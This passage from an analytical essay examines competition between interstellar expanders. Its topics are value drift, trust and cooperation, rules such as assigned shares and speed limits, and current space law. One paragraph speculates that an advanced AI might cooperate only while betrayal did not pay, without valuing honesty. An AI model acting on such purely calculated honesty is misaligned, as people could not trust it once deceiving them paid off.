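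Christiano and Carlsmith both point out, however, that an agent that cares about fragile human beings at home has something a rival can threaten, while the rival may have nothing comparable to lose. The rival can use that threat to extract concessions. How much it can extract depends on how well defense dominance protects living bodies, and not only machines and territory.

Guarding against value drift could require very few resources. If a probe's goals take up a billionth of its data, storing two extra copies adds two billionths. Checking on colonies takes more time, but the checks could happen while the colonies are still growing. In the earlier example of Hanson's model, the fastest colonies grew for 150 years before launching seeds 20 light-years away. A new colony could report to its parent and receive an answer in 40 years, long before it was ready to launch. Waiting for an answer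 from the original home would take much longer once the frontier had moved far away.

Stricter safeguards put an expander at a greater disadvantage. It might forbid its colonies to improve their own minds, in case the improvements changed their goals, while rivals who allowed it might invent better probes. Carlsmith notes that agents who don't care what their descendants value can skip all such precautions. But this advantage may not do much to promote their own values, because their descendants may want something else.

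### Whether trust makes expanders faster

Scruples might slow an expander only a little, and they could even be an advantage. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the transcript of a talk, Millidge argues that competition created much of human morality. A group whose members cooperate is stronger than the same people acting alone, so competition favors traits that hold groups together. On this view, kindness and friendship helped our ancestors gain allies, anger helped them punish cheats, and rules such as "thou shalt not steal" sum up long experience of what happens to thieves.

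Millidge also doubts that fierce competition makes everything alike. Plankton compete intensely in water that is much the same everywhere, yet no single kind has replaced all the others. When one kind becomes common, others gain by specializing against it. But this evidence comes from crowded waters, where organisms constantly affect each other. The leaders at a frontier have few neighbors, and a successful lineage can keep moving into places where nothing has had time to specialize against it.

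Millidge lists conditions that cooperative values need. The agents must have roughly equal power and something to gain from each other. They need to remember past dealings and know each other's reputations, to communicate well, and to have some way of discouraging cheats. The value of repeated dealings is easy to show with numbers. Suppose two coffee chains share a supplier and each earns 3 a month while both are honest. One could cheat and earn 5 in a single month, after which neither would trust the other and both would earn 1. If w is the chance each month that they will still be doing business the next month, honesty pays when

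3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w),

which means that w must be at least one half.

Strangers who meet at a fast frontier may have little reason to learn to be honest with each other. Two colonies 20 light-years apart need 40 years for a message and a reply. If both launch after 150 years and put most of their resources into the launch, they can complete fewer than four such exchanges before each has less to offer the other. Their descendants may never meet again. The colonies also have little to trade, because most goods would take too long to arrive.

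The conditions are much easier to meet within a single colony. Its members deal with each other every day for more than a century, and no one can build and launch a million seeds alone. A colony whose members trusted each other could spend less on guards, locks and disputes, and so launch earlier or send more seeds. Cooperation could also give an advantage to Hanson's threads, the groups of colonies that follow the same route outward, as it did to the yeast.

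The traits that help in this way are loyalty and fairness among partners, not mercy toward anyone who has nothing to offer. A reader of Millidge's talk noted that competition produced goodness among people of similar power, but that our treatment of other animals is not encouraging. Carlsmith makes the same point about locusts, who might be considerate to each other because it benefits them and still not care about the weak. Trust may therefore help a scrupulous expander make up for time lost to its other scruples, but an unscrupulous one can also learn to cooperate with its own kind.

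Even among partners, very capable agents may not need scruples to cooperate. Millidge suggests that people rely on simple moral rules partly because they can't calculate in every case whether betrayal would benefit them. An advanced AI might be able to, so it could cooperate for as long as that was the best policy, perhaps forever, without valuing honesty. AI systems might also be able to read each other's minds well enough to make cheating impossible. Honest agents would then no longer gain an advantage over dishonest ones by being trusted.

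## Rules that would end or tame the race

Fast expanders gain territory because unowned places go to whoever reaches them first. If another rule decided who gets what, speed would matter less, and selection for it would weaken. In a shopping center, for example, the landlord leases the units before opening day, so a coffee chain gains nothing by arriving first that day. The table compares four rules that might do something similar for a larger frontier.

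| Remedy | How it weakens the race | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning shares before anyone arrives | Speed wins no extra territory | Agreement on who gets what | Squatters arrive first and dig in |
| Limiting speed or the resources burned | Racers waste less | A way to check launches | Cheats gain a large lead |
| Banning agents that value only growth | Removes the rivals with least reason to hold back | A way to inspect values | Inspectors miss one, or values change later |
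| Putting one authority over all expansion | Leaves no rivals at the frontier | Control of every departure | Distance weakens it, or it becomes a tyranny |

### Shares before arrival

The group described earlier, which starts with 1 percent of all holdings and grows 20 percent faster than everyone else during a ten-billionfold expansion, ends up with about 47 percent under first possession. If everyone had divided the new territory in advance, in proportion to what they already held, the group would end up with 1 percent. If they had divided half the territory that way and raced for the rest, the group would end up with about 22 percent.

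People can agree on shares most easily while nobody knows who would win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which the United States and China each hold 10 units of resources and have an even chance of winning a race. The winner would end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. If each side values every tenfold increase equally, it would value the race the same as a guaranteed 100 units, but an even split would give it 5,000. Both sides would prefer the split unless one of them had more than about a 92 percent chance of winning.

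A power that values every unit equally has much less to gain from such a deal. The gamble is worth 5,000.5 units to it on average, slightly more than the split, so it would agree only to avoid the waste of racing. The groups that want the most territory may therefore be the hardest to persuade.

Any rule for dividing territory rewards something other than speed. Equal shares for every person would favor groups that added people quickly before the cutoff date, and digital people might do this very easily by copying themselves. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill lists the claims of digital people and future generations among many allocation questions that he cannot answer.

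Even an equal division may not last if people can sell their shares. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for part of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for very little, and a few insiders became enormously rich. Forethought suggests capping how much of a future share anyone can trade away early, perhaps at 10 percent.

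### Limits on speed and burning

Rivals could also keep the rule of first possession but agree to limit their speed. Reaching 0.999c takes more than 16 times as much energy as reaching 0.9c. If everyone kept to 0.9c, they would save most of that energy, and each galaxy would go to whoever was closest or started earliest.

The lower the speed limit, the more a probe gains by breaking it. Over a billion light-years, a probe that flies at 0.99c when the limit is 0.9c arrives 101 million years before rivals that obey the limit. If the limit is 0.999c and the probe flies at 0.9999c, its lead is less than a million years. A strict limit would therefore save more than a loose one but need much better policing. A cap on the resources each side may burn has the same weakness, although in the two-player contest for a galaxy it could save each player up to a quarter of a galaxy.

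According to Forethought, rivals can hold each other to such limits if they can observe each other's growth, no single violation would be decisive, and both care enough about the future. The United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to check each other's nuclear arsenals. They also agreed to restrict missile defenses, so that each stayed vulnerable to retaliation. In a defense-dominant world, rivals could not deter a cheat with the threat of military retaliation and would have to punish it in some other way, such as refusing to trade.

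### A ban on locusts

A listener at Carlsmith's talk suggested that people could allow every kind of value except a locust's. Carlsmith agreed that this would help if only a narrow range of values were dangerous, but thought people would also have to examine the other ways good agents might be at a disadvantage.

The ban would also have to hold in every colony. Suppose each colony has a one-in-a-million chance of ever producing locusts. With a million colonies, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent, and with ten million it is almost certain. Defense dominance reduces the danger, because locusts that arise deep inside settled territory have nowhere to expand. The ban matters most near the frontier, where inspectors would have the most trouble keeping up.

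### One authority

An authority with no rivals could expand at whatever pace it liked. Crawford, in *Brightening the Skies*, would begin by giving the United Nations more responsibility for space or by creating a World Space Agency, and thinks the logic eventually leads to a federal government of several planets. *A Brief Chat on World Government* argues for forbidding colonies on Mars or elsewhere until a world government exists, because once colonies exist, the speed of light would permanently split humanity into competing factions.

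Hanson expects governments to want such control for their own reasons. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, he predicts that a strong world government will probably emerge within a few centuries and manage economic competition, population growth and changes in people's values. Independent colonies could undo all of that, and would also lower the status of whoever runs the center. Governing them from home would be slow, because a colony 25 light-years away would wait 50 years for an answer to any request. Giving distant colonists an equal say would delay every decision for everyone else. A government would therefore be tempted to ban distant colonies, though it might still send machines to bring resources home, as long as they founded no settlements.

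Hanson thinks such a ban would put a civilization at a great disadvantage if it ever met one that had kept expanding. But he expects that meeting in about a billion years, which is too far away to matter much to officials compared with the problems they face now. Officials might also tell themselves that no such rivals exist. One reader doubted that any ban could last, since thousands of people a year escape even from North Korea.

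### Why rules must take effect before departure

Suppose a group breaks the rules by secretly launching a probe at 0.99c toward an empty star system 10 light-years away. A police ship at 0.999c can overtake the probe in time only if it leaves within 33 days of the launch. A radio warning sent at launch would arrive 37 days before the probe, but it would help only if somebody was already there to act on it. The police can therefore guard only places they have already occupied, and to guard every place they would have to win the race themselves.

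Once the probe has landed, defense dominance begins to protect the rule-breaker. Stone, in *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, thinks a new settlement might remain easy to attack for about 20 years, until it has built its first large swarm of solar collectors. After that, Stone estimates, it could hold off an attacker with five times its resources, or possibly twenty times. If police 10 light-years away learn of the settlement only when its light reaches them, they need at least 20 years to respond, because the light takes 10 years to arrive and their ships take at least another 10. Police any farther away would arrive too late, and the squatters could keep the star system even if it had been assigned to another group in advance.

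Rules therefore have to be enforced before departure, when a few large installations may control who can leave. Stone points out that whoever collected most of the Sun's energy could stop others from setting out, for instance by blocking the laser pushing their ship. The November 2026 podcast notes in Forethought's *ForeWord* describe a nearer possibility, in which SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity, which it might use to lock rivals out of space. The rivals might respond by jamming, hacking or attacking launch sites.

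Ships could also carry their own enforcers. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, Forethought's MacAskill describes how countries could build an AI whose goal is to uphold a treaty or constitution. They would design all military and police machines to obey it, store copies of it in many places, and use the original to check that later versions had not changed. If every departing ship had such an AI in charge, nobody would need to chase the ships. But every group able to launch would have to install one and trust the others' inspections.

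### When a rival wants the race

Assigned shares and speed limits suit races that every participant would rather avoid. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that participants can agree to end such races, partly because better technology may make promises easier to keep.

Such agreements are much less useful against a locust. A weak one might accept a guaranteed share larger than it could win by racing, but it would not slow down in exchange for others slowing down. Carlsmith compares cooperating with such a rival to cooperating with a leopard. Other agents would have to prevent locusts from arising or keep them too small to be dangerous, and either would require power over people who had not agreed to it.

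Carlsmith finds the prospect of strong control frightening. It could mean limits on colonization, reproduction, technology and military strength, and enough foresight to notice dangerous changes of values anywhere. He compares it to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that none could overthrow him. People who favor strong control usually picture the best version of it, but they might get one that is totalitarian, incompetent or stagnant. He still concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least where locusts are concerned.

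Defense dominance makes a mistake here harder to correct. If a cruel government holds star systems that are easy to defend, outsiders cannot remove it. An AI that faithfully upholds a constitution would also uphold its errors.

In *Ends of History and Future Histories in the Longue Duree*, Pope considers a lighter form of control, in which societies live as they please under a few hard rules, such as no interstellar war and no runaway colonization. Pope expects some libertarians to call this permanent tyranny, and replies that a selfish few should not be free to prevent astronomically many others from having good lives. In a defense-dominant world, the rule against war would need little enforcement, but someone would still have to control departures to prevent runaway colonization.

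### Where current law rewards arriving first

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty appears to reject first possession. Article II forbids countries to appropriate outer space, the Moon or any other celestial body, whether by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. But the treaty leaves every country free to use space, has little on how to share a crowded site, and lets members withdraw on a year's notice. It makes each government responsible for authorizing and supervising what its companies do in space, so governments already have a legal means of controlling departures.

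Reason's *Space Is an Opportunity To Rethink Property Rights* reports almost universal agreement that Article II also rules out private claims to territory. People disagree about whether it covers extracted material too. Without claiming any territory, the United States settled that question for its own citizens and companies with a 2015 law that lets them own and sell resources they extract in space. As under the old rule for wild bison, miners own only what they take, so they have little reason to leave any for later. Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have passed their own space mining laws, as 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* notes.

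Stone argues that existing law would let a single company take control of most of the Sun's energy, because mining asteroids, building solar panels and collecting sunlight all have legal precedents. MacAskill thinks it is unclear which private uses on that scale would violate the treaty.

The Artemis Accords are nonbinding principles that the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020, and dozens more have joined since. Extracting resources does not in itself count as appropriation under the Accords. A country can also announce a safety zone, an area where other activities could harmfully interfere with its own, and the other signatories agree to notify it and coordinate before working there. The zone should be no larger than the work requires and should end when the work does. The first arrival gets no title to the land, but it can influence who works nearby for as long as it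 keeps operating. That could be valuable on the Moon, which typically has fewer than ten key sites for any given purpose, each a few kilometers across.

In August 2025 Sean Duffy, then NASA's acting administrator, told the agency to speed up plans for a nuclear reactor on the Moon, warning that the first country to build one could declare a "keep-out zone" that would hinder American plans. No treaty gives a country the right to exclude others in this way, but a working reactor would give them a practical reason to stay away.

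Rules for radio frequencies and orbital positions are more developed. Countries file for them with the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. In most frequency bands, satellites filed for later must avoid interfering with those filed for earlier. Some countries reserved places for satellites that existed only on paper, so a claim now lapses unless a satellite begins operating within seven years of the filing. Since 2019, operators of many large constellations have also had to deploy a tenth of their satellites within two years after that deadline, half within five and all within seven. These deadlines discourage empty claims, but they favor whoever can launch fastest.

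In some bands, however, the union has reserved frequencies and a position above the equator for every member country, including those that have never had a satellite. This system assigns shares before arrival, and it works partly because satellites using the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other's signals, so even the strongest countries need the rules. A latecomer to a well-defended star system would have no similar way to make the first settler cooperate. In low orbit, where about 10,000 satellites were operating in mid-2025, no international authority enforces traffic rules.

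### Proposals for new rules

Reformers disagree about whether the law should encourage first possession or prevent it. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Homesteading the Final Frontier* supports a law that would make the United States recognize private land claims in space under certain conditions, so that settlers could sell the land or borrow against it. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* (2025) argues for defending the treaty's treatment of space as a commons against corporate pressure for private ownership.

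MacAskill fears that the world will drift into "seizers keepers," and would rather delay large-scale claims until people have worked out something better. In an essay for Forethought, he suggests bans on taking more than a certain amount, a requirement that several countries approve each claim, or rules that apply only once the space economy reaches 1 percent of Earth's. New laws and treaties could also require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or makes claims there. He thinks such a clause might meet little resistance now. In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, he adds that countries could agree to read the Outer Space Treaty so that seizing resources is clearly illegal, or design a replacement in case the treaty breaks down.

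80,000 Hours also favors deciding in advance how to allocate property and settle disputes, but warns that if everyone had to share everything, nobody would have much reason to go. It suggests that countries may agree more easily about distant stars than nearby asteroids. Governments can't be confident of lasting long enough to benefit from the stars, so they give up little by being generous. It also suggests requiring that uncrewed missions be able to respond to messages from Earth after launch, so that people could still change a settlement's course. But it acknowledges that later decisions may undo early rules, or that early rules may lock in a bad system.

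MacAskill answers the second worry by proposing that commitments be explicitly temporary. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years, and those agreements took effect four years later. Delaying the permanent terms helped persuade other countries to join.

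A temporary ban on departures fits this approach well because people can lift it later, but a temporary license to settle does not, since settlers will not come home when it expires. The ban could still start a new race as its end approached, with each side preparing to leave on the first day, like the settlers who lined up at the border of Oklahoma. Agreeing on shares while the ban was still in force would remove much of the reason to race.
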